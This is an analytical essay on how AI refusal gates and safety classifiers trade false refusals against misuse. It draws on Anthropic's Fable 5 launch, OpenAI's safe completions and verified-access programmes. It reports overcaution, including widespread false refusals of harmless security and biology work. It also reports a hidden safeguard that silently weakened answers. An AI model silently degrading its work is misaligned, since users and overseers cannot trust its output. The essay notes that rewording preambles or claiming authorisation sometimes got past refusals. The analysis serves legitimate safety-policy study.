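A model can't look up how many senders of a message are harmful, so Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 users who send the same message. In one example, the users ask which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are probably curious or concerned about safety, the information is easy to find, and it helps people avoid accidents, so Anthropic concludes that Claude can probably explain which chemicals to keep apart and why. In terms of the threshold, both the odds of harm and the effective cost ratio are low.

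Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant when someone asks for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home. The cost rule supports much of this added hesitancy. A parent who wants to store cleaning products safely has little use for a production method, so a larger share of the people who ask for one probably intend harm. Anthropic also says that providing the instructions without hesitation would be out of keeping with Claude's character, even if the user could find them elsewhere.

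That reason doesn't count when calculating whether a refusal is efficient. If refusing prevents no harm, a reluctance to answer is taste-based discrimination. One could argue that a decent person doesn't help with an apparent wrong even if someone else would. This is a respectable moral defense of refusing, but it doesn't make the refusal efficient.

Anthropic's remarks about extreme cases imply that the harm from helping one malicious asker, relative to the harm from refusing one legitimate asker, varies enormously between topics. Refusing everyone because one asker in a million is malicious is efficient only if this ratio is about a million or more, while helping when most askers mean harm is efficient only if the ratio is below 1. A single level of caution for every topic would therefore be badly wrong for many of them.

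Some considerations Anthropic asks Claude to weigh can't be expressed as a cost ratio. Anthropic holds that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the result, and that harm Claude causes directly is generally worse than harm it makes easier for someone else to cause. An efficient rule would count the same damage equally in each case. Under such a rule, a user's stated reason matters only if it changes who is likely to be sending the request, which depends on how readily dishonest people give the same reason.

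Treating replies as policies also requires choosing whether a policy covers a single message or the whole conversation. Anthropic notes that users may split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. If the policy covers single messages, the model might answer every piece, because most people who send any one of them are harmless. Far fewer harmless people would ask for all the pieces, and a policy for the whole conversation can take this into account.

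A developer's incentives may distort how it weighs false refusals against harmful answers. A false refusal mostly hurts the person who receives it, and it rarely makes the news. Suppose that in the 10,000-request example, answering a harmful request is really 50 times as bad as a false refusal, but the developer notices only a tenth of the harm from false refusals. It will act as if answering a harmful request were 500 times as bad and refuse everything, which does as much harm as 9,900 false refusals. Refusing on the wording would have done as much harm as 1,990. The distortion could also go the other way, because the victims of misuse are mostly outsiders while satisfied users bring in revenue.

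Anthropic tries to counter excessive caution by telling Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. It says the drawbacks of such replies include missing information, lost business value and damage to the case that safety and helpfulness are compatible. It also considers it a mistake to judge a request harmful from superficial features. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect these intentions.

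### Partial answers

A gate can often give a partial answer, such as explaining how a type of attack works but leaving out the code. Let v be the share of a full answer's value that a partial answer keeps for a harmless asker, and let x be the share of the harm that it still makes possible. The loss is then 1 − v for each harmless request and x times the cost ratio for each harmful one.

Suppose v is 0.6, x is 0.05 and the loss ratio is 100. For the 1,070 requests with alarming wording, partial answers give a loss of 990 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.05 × 100 = 796, compared with 990 for refusals and 8,000 for full answers. For the 8,930 requests without alarming wording, full answers are still best, with a loss of 2,000 compared with 3,664 for partial answers. Replacing refusals with partial answers reduces the total loss from 2,990 to 2,796.

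When v is greater than x, a partial answer is the best choice for requests where the odds of harm multiplied by the cost ratio lie between (1 − v)/(1 − x) and v/x, or between 0.42 and 12 with these numbers. With only two options, the gate switches from answering to refusing when that product passes 1, so the partial answer replaces some full answers as well as some refusals. At a cost ratio of 10, for instance, the total cost falls, but the 990 harmless askers who use alarming words lose 40 per cent of the value they would have received from full answers.

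OpenAI's work on what it calls safe completions shows how a developer can train a model to give such answers. Yuan and colleagues first trained the model to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training favours those that score well. The score was

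reward = helpfulness × safety

with both terms between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe reply has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe but useless reply earns little, which gives the model a reason to offer something even when it can't give the full answer.

This reward contains neither a base rate nor a cost ratio. The safety score measures how well a reply follows OpenAI's written policy, so the people who write the policy must judge in advance how much detail is too much. Under that policy, a model can answer a question about the most effective methods of car thieves with a broad overview of well-known techniques. It should refuse someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. In principle, the cost rule leads to the same refusal, because a declared intention raises the odds of harm so much that even a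 partial answer may no longer be worth the risk.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Another model graded their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. On prompts with unclear intent, the model trained on safe completions was safer, and its safe replies were slightly more helpful. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. But a model could gain a point on that scale just by giving general safety advice (2 points) instead of a bare refusal (1 point). For efficiency, the result on unclear prompts matters more, because a gate is most likely to misjudge people there.

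Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated grader. They compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without being given OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87 per cent for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

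In the calculation, x roughly corresponds to the severity of the remaining failures. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the method can't explain the whole difference. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model's unsafe replies were also less severe, but it failed slightly more often on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. One would expect a small increase in minor failures from a model that tries to give part of an answer.

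How much a partial answer helps depends on the asker. An overview may satisfy a student, but for an engineer who needs one particular figure, v is close to zero and a reply that omits the figure is little better than a refusal. If the reply doesn't disclose the omission, it can be worse than a refusal, because the engineer may rely on it instead of looking elsewhere. Anthropic wants Claude to say when it is withholding something, though Claude needn't always say why.

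*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more limited approach. It steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. This can make a false refusal less harmful to the user without giving attackers much more help, but it doesn't reduce the number of harmless people who are refused.

### When some people's messages are harder to read

The 10,000-request example treats alarming wording as either present or absent. Most messages give more graded evidence of what the sender wants, and some people's messages give clearer evidence than others'. Edmund Phelps's model of hiring, in which an employer combines a noisy test score with a group average, covers such cases. In Fang and Moro's version, the score, or signal, equals a worker's true skill plus random error. If skill and error both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of skill is

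estimate = [S / (S + N)] × signal + [N / (S + N)] × group mean

where S is the variance of skill within the group and N is the variance of the error, or noise.

For refusals, the riskiness of a request takes the place of skill, and higher is worse. Suppose two groups of senders both have a mean riskiness of 2 and a variance of 1, but the noise in their messages has a variance of 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. A sender from each group writes a reassuring message, with a signal of 0. The estimated riskiness is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 for the sender from the first group and ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5 for the sender from the second. A gate that refuses anything above 1.25 would answer the first sender and refuse the second.

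People whose messages show their intent less clearly therefore gain less from being innocent. Fang and Moro mention language barriers between employers and minority workers as a possible source of noisier signals. For a gate, the equivalent might be a message in the sender's second language, or a short question with no context. Asking a clarifying question or checking the user's identity or profession could reduce the noise.

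Noise also has the opposite effect on people who look dangerous. With an alarming signal of 4, the estimate is 3 for the sender with clearer messages and only 2.5 for the sender with noisier ones. Aigner and Cain (1977) base an objection on this effect in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*. If two groups have the same average ability and employers pay workers their expected productivity, the groups receive the same average pay even if one group's signals are noisier. Members of the noisier group with high scores earn less than their counterparts, but members with low scores earn more, and the differences cancel out.

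Aigner and Cain argue that economic discrimination means unequal pay for equal ability, not unequal pay for equal test scores. They conclude that economic models of this kind probably don't explain most discrimination in the labour market. By their reasoning, a language model's refusal of one innocent person isn't evidence that the person's group does worse overall.

But the cancelling depends on pay rising smoothly with the estimate, whereas a gate has a cutoff because it must either answer or refuse. Aigner and Cain also describe a model with a cutoff, based on work by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. They thought it more relevant to college admissions than to jobs. In their extreme case, two groups are equally able, but a test measures one group's ability perfectly and gives no information about the other's. If employers hire only applicants whose expected ability is above the overall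 average, they hire half of the first group and nobody from the second.

When the difference in noise is less extreme, the cutoff determines which group is disadvantaged. With the numbers from the two groups of senders, a gate that refuses above an estimated riskiness of 3 would refuse 7.9 per cent of the group with clearer messages and 2.3 per cent of the group with noisier ones. Noise helps the second group because it keeps most of their estimates near the mean, which is below the cutoff. If the gate refuses above 1, the mean is above the cutoff, and the gate would answer 7.9 per cent of the clearer group but only 2.3 per cent of the noisier one.

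So unclear messages may do little harm to a group on topics where a gate answers by default, and more where it refuses by default, which is also where innocent people suffer most. With the cutoff at 1, the gate would refuse half of the senders with a true riskiness of 0 in the clearer group, but 88 per cent in the noisier group. These percentages are only illustrations, since riskiness is rarely so neatly distributed, but the reversal occurs whenever the cutoff moves from one side of the shared mean to the other.

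Aigner and Cain point out that noise can also create an average difference if an employer dislikes uncertainty and marks down every worker whose ability is hard to judge. A gate could similarly add a penalty for the uncertainty that remains after it reads a message. The remaining variance is S × N/(S + N), which is 0.5 for the clearer group and 0.75 for the noisier one. If the penalty equals this variance, the average estimates become 2.5 and 2.75, although the groups are equally risky.

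Aigner and Cain doubted that this effect could be large in hiring, partly because a big firm can spread its risk over many workers. A developer that handles millions of requests can likewise spread the risk of small harms, such as a rude poem or a petty fraud, but not the risk of a rare catastrophe, which no number of correctly answered requests would offset. A penalty for uncertainty is therefore easier to justify for a question about pathogens than for one about lock-picking, though it would lead to more refusals for people who write unclearly about pathogens.

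## Safety classifiers that block broadly on purpose

Anthropic imposed something like this penalty when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was more capable than any the company had previously offered to the public, and Anthropic believed that its skills in biology and hacking could give attackers help they couldn't find elsewhere. The company added classifiers tuned to be cautious and admitted at launch that they were stricter than ideal. Because Anthropic knowingly accepted many of the resulting false refusals, its decision can be tested against the threshold rule, under which a gate should refuse once the odds of harm exceed 1 divided by the cost ratio.

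### What the gate covered

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists four areas that the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training a competing model on Fable 5's answers), and frontier AI development. The cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block offensive work and anything that could serve either attackers or defenders. The biology and chemistry classifiers blocked most requests on those subjects. The AI development classifiers were narrower, targeting work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train the largest models.

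Cybersecurity requests went through two checks. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screened all traffic. It passed anything suspicious to a separate language model, and their combined results determined whether the conversation was blocked.

In Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead, and users saw a notice about the switch. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a block and a code giving the reason by default, though they could set up a fallback. The same false alarm could therefore give an app user a slightly worse answer and stop a developer's unattended program.

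Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95 per cent of sessions. These data don't give a false refusal rate, because the remaining sessions include both harmful and harmless requests, and one session can contain many requests. The figure also averages over very different users. A June 2026 news report, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, relays immunologist Derya Unutmaz's complaint that the word "cancer" alone triggered the biology safeguard. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several outside organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5, and gives a fallback rate of 100 per cent on one coding test, ProgramBench.

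### Why Anthropic wanted a wide margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the policy as a "safety margin". Classifiers make mistakes, so a boundary drawn where harmful requests begin would let some harmful requests through. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary further out to also block requests it knows are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only material unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

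Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It later said this was partly because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Good and bad uses of biology are hard to tell apart because the work can be identical. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic added that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

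### The complaints about security work

According to one early bug report, Fable 5 refused to help edit an application security architect's résumé. Such a résumé is full of security vocabulary but has no obvious use in an attack. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

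Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, after the US government restricted foreign access to it, and redeployed it on 1 July. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restriction. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* makes clear that they were mainly criticizing the government rather than the classifiers, but some of their concerns applied to both. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that any fix for the government's concern would make the model less useful to defenders.

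Her prediction was right, at least at first. The model returned with an additional classifier, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users soon complained that the filters were blocking many software development tasks, according to *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* (2026). The filters blocked routine code review for security researchers, because that work involves looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's diagram of the gate gave finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request that the classifiers would block.

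These reports show that the gate blocked harmless work, which Anthropic had never denied. We can't tell from them how often this happened, because people rarely file a bug report when a model answers them.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch, when the safeguard on AI development detected such work, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, including Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and called the practice appalling. Anthropic apologised the next day, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

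Anthropic explained in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (2026) that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. Even so, a hidden safeguard is probably worse for harmless users, for the same reason that an undisclosed partial answer is. It also affects people whose requests don't trigger it, because nobody can be sure that a poor answer is the model's best attempt.

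Critics also questioned the motive. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up developers who might lack adequate safeguards, but was unsure how severe that risk was. But it also called these measures "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of the same document. If their purpose was to hold back rivals, they resemble refusals that protect a company's reputation.

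### How the gate narrowed

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent, while harmful and dual-use research requests still generally triggered the classifier. Fable 5 could now answer everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less.

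Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, anyone could now use it to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive software. Developers have their own source code, whereas an outside attacker often has only the compiled version, so a lack of source code is a better proxy for harm than the topic of vulnerabilities. This proxy still leads to mistakes, because an analyst who finds malware on a company's server usually has no source code for it either.

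Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in Fable 5.1's classifiers because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor. The company still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. By October 2026, all users could use Anthropic's generally available models to review code for security and find vulnerabilities in their own source code. The classifiers could still interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether an attack works, unless the user had joined the company's verification programme.

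### Blocks by classifiers and refusals by models

A developer can make a model refuse less often without making the whole service less restrictive. Anthropic tested its models without the production classifiers on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, in seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent of them and Fable 5.1 refused none. Anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that Fable 5 had no problem with false refusals, but the scores exclude blocks by the classifiers. The prompts were also not a sample of ordinary use, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the share of sessions that had a fallback.

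Jordan recorded the two kinds of refusal separately on public test sets. The table shows the percentage of supposedly harmless prompts that each model refused in its own words. For Claude Opus 5, the only model with a substantial rate of classifier blocks, it also shows the percentage that a classifier blocked.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, stopped by a classifier | 1.2 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
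| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6 per cent of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, and the classifier blocked about three quarters of those. Opus 5 is the least restrictive of the six models if only its own refusals are counted, but including the blocks makes it more restrictive than Gemini 3.1 Pro and close to GPT-5 mini. Researchers who don't separate blocks from refusals could easily attribute the classifier's blocks to the model's training. Retraining Opus 5 on harmless examples would not reduce these blocks unless Anthropic also changed the classifier.

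XSTest is now too easy to distinguish these models, since none of them refuses more than 3 per cent of its harmless prompts. They still refuse 15 to 45 per cent of the prompts in *FalseReject*. Because of how *FalseReject* selected its prompts, its scores, like those from OR-Bench-Hard, are a poor guide to ordinary use and are more useful for comparing models. The table gives no figure for Fable 5, whose classifiers were probably stricter than those around Opus 5.

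### Whether the wide margin was efficient

Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 works like giving a partial answer, so its threshold can be lower than a refusal's. Suppose that Opus 4.8 preserves 80 per cent of the answer's value for a harmless asker and enables 20 per cent of the harm. The fallback is then better than a reply from Fable 5 when the odds of harm, multiplied by the ratio of the harm to the answer's value, exceed (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.25, compared with 1 for an outright refusal.

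This advantage depends on the weaker model setting attackers back more than other users, which may not happen in advanced security work. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building attacks on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Anthropic reports that the model underlying Fable 5 reached 78 per cent of the test's milestones with its safeguards off, and Opus 4.8 reached 40 per cent. A defender who needs to reproduce an attack loses about as much from the switch to Opus 4.8 as an attacker does. If each lost half, the fallback would be no better than a refusal. It works much better for a biology student, whose homework Opus 4.8 can probably do almost as well.

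Widening a classifier should also be judged separately from using one at all. If 100 of a million sessions are harmful, a narrow classifier might flag 10,000 sessions and catch 95 of the harmful ones, while a wide one might flag 50,000 and catch 99. About one in 505 of the sessions the wide classifier flags is harmful, but the extra 40,000 flags catch only four more harmful sessions, or one in 10,000. If flagged sessions go to a fallback that preserves 80 per cent of the value and 20 per cent of the harm, the wide classifier is better than none when the harm from a harmful session is more than about 126 times the value of a benign one. Widening the narrow classifier is worthwhile only when that ratio is above about 2,500.

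In biology, the ratio of harms could easily be that high. If helping one would-be maker of a biological weapon were as bad as refusing 10 million harmless requests, the same fallback would be justified at odds of 1 to 40 million. The 85 per cent cut in August suggests that once Anthropic had a better classifier, it was willing to let through most of the biology requests flagged at launch. With stakes this high, the original gate could still have been efficient.

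The case for blocking broadly is weaker for routine security work. Anthropic examined one set of vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found and confirmed that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find them too. It described this as routine defensive work that the safeguards were meant to block only out of caution. When the fallback model can do the same task, switching to it prevents almost no harm. The switch has little effect on someone using the app, but a developer whose program stops altogether loses more. The decision to allow searches of source code in Fable 5.1 is consistent with the earlier block having been too broad.

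Anthropic's argument about delay strongly supports blocking broadly as a temporary measure, provided that a narrower classifier really wasn't ready. If the only alternative in June was to hold Fable 5 back, biologists lost little from the broad classifier, because they would have been using an older model anyway, and everyone else got access sooner. Outsiders can't check whether a narrower classifier was ready, and the argument gets weaker the longer the broad blocking lasts.

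The public evidence covers only part of what the threshold rule requires. Anthropic has published the approximate share of sessions with a fallback, test results for both the stronger and the weaker model, and evidence that the classifiers catch what they should, such as flagging 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench. But in its posts on the Fable 5 safeguards, it doesn't state what share of flagged requests were harmful, how many more harmful requests the wide margin caught than a narrower one would have, or how many false refusals it would accept to prevent one serious misuse. The first two would be hard to estimate even for Anthropic, because attackers adapt. Even if almost none of the requests in the margin are harmful while the classifiers block them, attackers might send more harmful ones if the classifiers stopped.

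## Stated purpose and verified credentials

A system that refuses broadly needs some way to let legitimate users through, and the simplest is to let them explain themselves. An analyst asking about malware can add "I'm on the response team and this is our server" in a few seconds. However, among the competition requests that Campbell and colleagues studied, the models refused requests containing a claim of authorisation almost twice as often as those without one.

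### Requests from student defenders

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, students compete against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests from the competition, GPT-4o refused 10.2 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6 per cent.

Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword. Eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", counted as attack vocabulary. Another list, including "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), "authorized" and "our network", counted as a claim of authorisation.

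| Requests | Refused (per cent) |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5 |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2 |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8 |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6 |
| Same tasks, with the claim edited out | 13.7 |
| With attack vocabulary and a claim | 50.0 |
| With attack vocabulary but no claim | 28.7 |

The edited requests are the closest thing in the study to an experiment. Llama refused one student's request for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which the student wanted for a competition try-out. Llama gave a full answer to a rewritten version that described the try-out as a "challenge" and the aim as improving skills.

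Refusals also varied by task. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (configuring a system to make it harder to attack), 34.3 per cent about malware analysis, 22.7 per cent about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9 per cent about responding to incidents. They refused no requests about analysing logs.

### How far to trust the figures

A program counted the refusals by searching the replies for set phrases. Some were plain refusals, such as "I'm unable to", but others were warnings that something "could be used for" harm, so a reply that helped and added a warning could count as a refusal. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand. The program matched their majority label 80 per cent of the time, and it classed 50 per cent of the replies as refusals, compared with 35 per cent for the researchers.

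The true refusal rates are therefore probably lower. The differences between groups may also be overstated, because a model seems more likely to add a misuse warning when a request mentions an exploit.

Some of the figures also depend on very few requests. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack word, about 130 contained a claim, and about ten contained both. The 50 per cent refusal rate for requests with both, the highest in the table, therefore amounts to roughly five refusals.

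The vocabulary comparison is observational. The requests with and without attack words were different requests, although Campbell and colleagues call the ones without them "semantically equivalent", and a student who writes "payload" may also be asking for something more dangerous. Claims of authorisation are similarly hard to isolate, because the list of phrases used to identify them includes "defender", which is also the name of the antivirus program built into Windows. A question about switching off that program could therefore count as a claim of authorisation.

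Editing out the claim partly addresses this, since the task stays roughly the same. But Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting requests that the models had already refused, and the models might have answered some of these on a second attempt without the edit. The researchers report no control like the one in Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita's synonym test, so part of the drop from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent may be chance.

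Attack words also explain few of the refusals, since about 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none of the eleven words. A feature missing from most refused requests can't predict them well, even if it matters a lot where it appears. This helps to explain why vocabulary and claims together predicted refusals barely better than guessing, while embeddings did much better. Refused requests also tended to resemble each other. Among the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused one, 32.7 per cent were also refused, compared with 12.3 per cent for the neighbours of an answered one.

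The models are also old. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) put 50 benign cybersecurity requests to eight newer models, which answered nearly all of them. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Both can be true if newer models answer ordinary defensive questions and refuse mainly the work that would help an attacker most. In that case the 12.2 per cent figure is weak evidence about today's models, though the effect of claiming authorisation might remain. Nobody seems to have repeated that part of the study on newer models.

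### When an excuse counts against the asker

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations for why models refuse more often when users justify their requests. The justification may be a sign to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. Campbell and colleagues regard both as failures, but it may be quite rational to give less benefit of the doubt to people who offer a good excuse.

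In the 10,000-request example, 80 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones have alarming wording, so the odds that such a request is harmful are about 1 to 12. Suppose half of these harmful requests and a tenth of the harmless ones also include a claim of good purpose. Of those, 40 are harmful and 99 are harmless, which raises the odds of harm to about 1 to 2.5. This could happen if dishonest people prepare a story because they expect a refusal, and honest people rarely think to justify a routine question.

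If the shares are the other way round, 8 harmful and 495 harmless requests include the claim, and the odds that such a request is harmful fall to about 1 to 62. The same claim, which may be true, would then count in the asker's favour. We can't tell from Campbell and colleagues' study which case is closer to reality, because it includes no harmful requests and so doesn't measure how often harmful askers make such claims.

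The answer could also differ between groups of users. False claims may be common enough among the public to justify some suspicion, but there were presumably none in the competition. A model that was equally suspicious of the competition's participants would be practising inaccurate statistical discrimination, even if its estimate of how common false claims are was right for the public.

A reassuring claim doesn't always change the decision. At a cost ratio of 100, odds of 1 to 62 that the asker is harmful are still too risky. At a cost ratio of 50, the gate should answer, helping 495 harmless askers but also answering 8 harmful ones.

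But once the claim works, dishonest people have a reason to copy it. If two of the other 72 people making harmful requests added the same sentence, it would appear in 10 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones. The odds of harm would then be slightly above 1 to 50, and the gate should go back to refusing. A claim that takes no effort to make can therefore stop being useful evidence soon after a gate begins to accept it.

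Economists call unverified claims about purpose cheap talk. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic 1982 result that a message carries less information as the interests of its sender and receiver diverge, until it carries none. An honest analyst and a gate's designers want much the same thing, but an attacker doesn't, and the gate can't distinguish the analyst's claim from the attacker's.

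An admission of bad intent is easier to believe than a claim of good intent, since hardly anyone gains by faking one. Anthropic refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose, even from the security professionals it gives the most freedom. Attackers can avoid this refusal by not stating their purpose, so it stops only the careless ones.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) start from the weakness of stated purposes. They found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different preamble. The actions included searching a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, downloading them and clearing the activity logs. Refusing a person who announces a bad purpose may be reasonable, but the models also helped with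 these actions when the preamble changed.

Linder and colleagues propose that a gate ignore the stated purpose and judge the technical content. Their five measures are how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how harmful that attack would be, how much expertise the answer demonstrates, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things.

The odds of harm depend on how often attackers ask as well as how often legitimate users do, so the gate has to account for both. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding the figure for attackers. Under their approach, an attacker couldn't get help just by changing the story. It wouldn't help the malware analyst, whose request has the same technical content as the attacker's. For cases like this, they suggest giving more freedom to users whose identity the provider has checked.

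### What makes a claim credible

*Verification Required* (2026) models a game in which making a claim costs the sender something, the receiver can check some claims, and a sender caught in a blatant lie is penalized. Depending on the costs, honest and dishonest senders may send different messages, the same message, or a mixture. The receiver learns something only when their messages differ at least partly.

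To screen out dishonest people, a check has to cost them more, relative to what they stand to gain, than it costs honest people. Suppose access to a less restricted model is worth $300 to an independent researcher and $1,000 to a criminal. A $400 fee would keep out the researcher and admit the criminal. A check that takes $20 worth of the researcher's time but exposes the criminal to an expected penalty of $2,000 would do the opposite.

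An identity check provides some evidence of intent, because showing a passport is a small nuisance to most honest people but gives a criminal's real name to a company that keeps records. A subscription or a physical security key costs everyone about the same, so having one is little evidence of intent. The key is meant to stop a thief from taking over an account after its honest owner has passed the checks.

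### The two access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic now both tie authorisation to a user's account instead of relying on what the user claims in a message. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February 2026, and the programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October. The table shows the tiers as of December 2026.

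| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, developing attack code |
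| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses.

The checks on individuals mostly verify identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an outside company, Persona, checks government identification and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.

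In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes applying to the program shortly before the October changes. Van de Meer is a German researcher who finds exposed systems and alerts their owners. The classifier had interrupted one of van de Meer's sessions, though it involved nothing offensive. The application required a photo ID, a form about the intended use and publicly verifiable evidence, for which van de Meer submitted public profiles and a technical blog dating back to 2003. Van de Meer still thought it right to restrict such work by default.

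Organisations face more checks, especially in the higher tiers. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona first verifies the business and OpenAI then reviews its suitability. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants organisations to attest to background checks and controls on their devices and networks. A testing firm must also show evidence such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without such evidence must have been in business for at least a year and provide two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access together with the US government.

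Approval relaxes some safeguards more than others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its standard safeguards and only 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, which removed the automated checks around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained to refuse less and offered through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

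The test shows that an account check can switch off a classifier while leaving the model's own refusals almost unchanged. OpenAI had to train another model to change those refusals. OpenAI designed the test around the kinds of requests that models usually refuse, so the results don't show that Blue is useless for everyday defence.

OpenAI also applies its standard safeguards to its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, even for Blue users. Only Red reduces refusals on these models, and individuals can't currently apply for it. Anthropic offers its most capable models to individuals with Defense Access, but the tier doesn't cover penetration testing or developing attack code.

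Some requests remain off limits to everyone. Anthropic's list includes extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline by overloading it), and mass destruction of data. Its programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved analyst still faces the usual restrictions on biology. In May 2026, OpenAI said it would continue to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

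In practice, the limit on credential theft seems to depend on the tier. In one of OpenAI's August examples, the request was for a program to bypass a Mac's password protection and decrypt the browser's cookies, which websites use to recognise a logged-in user. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without Blue, and the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the program. The request included no purpose, so OpenAI was relying only on what it knew about the account.

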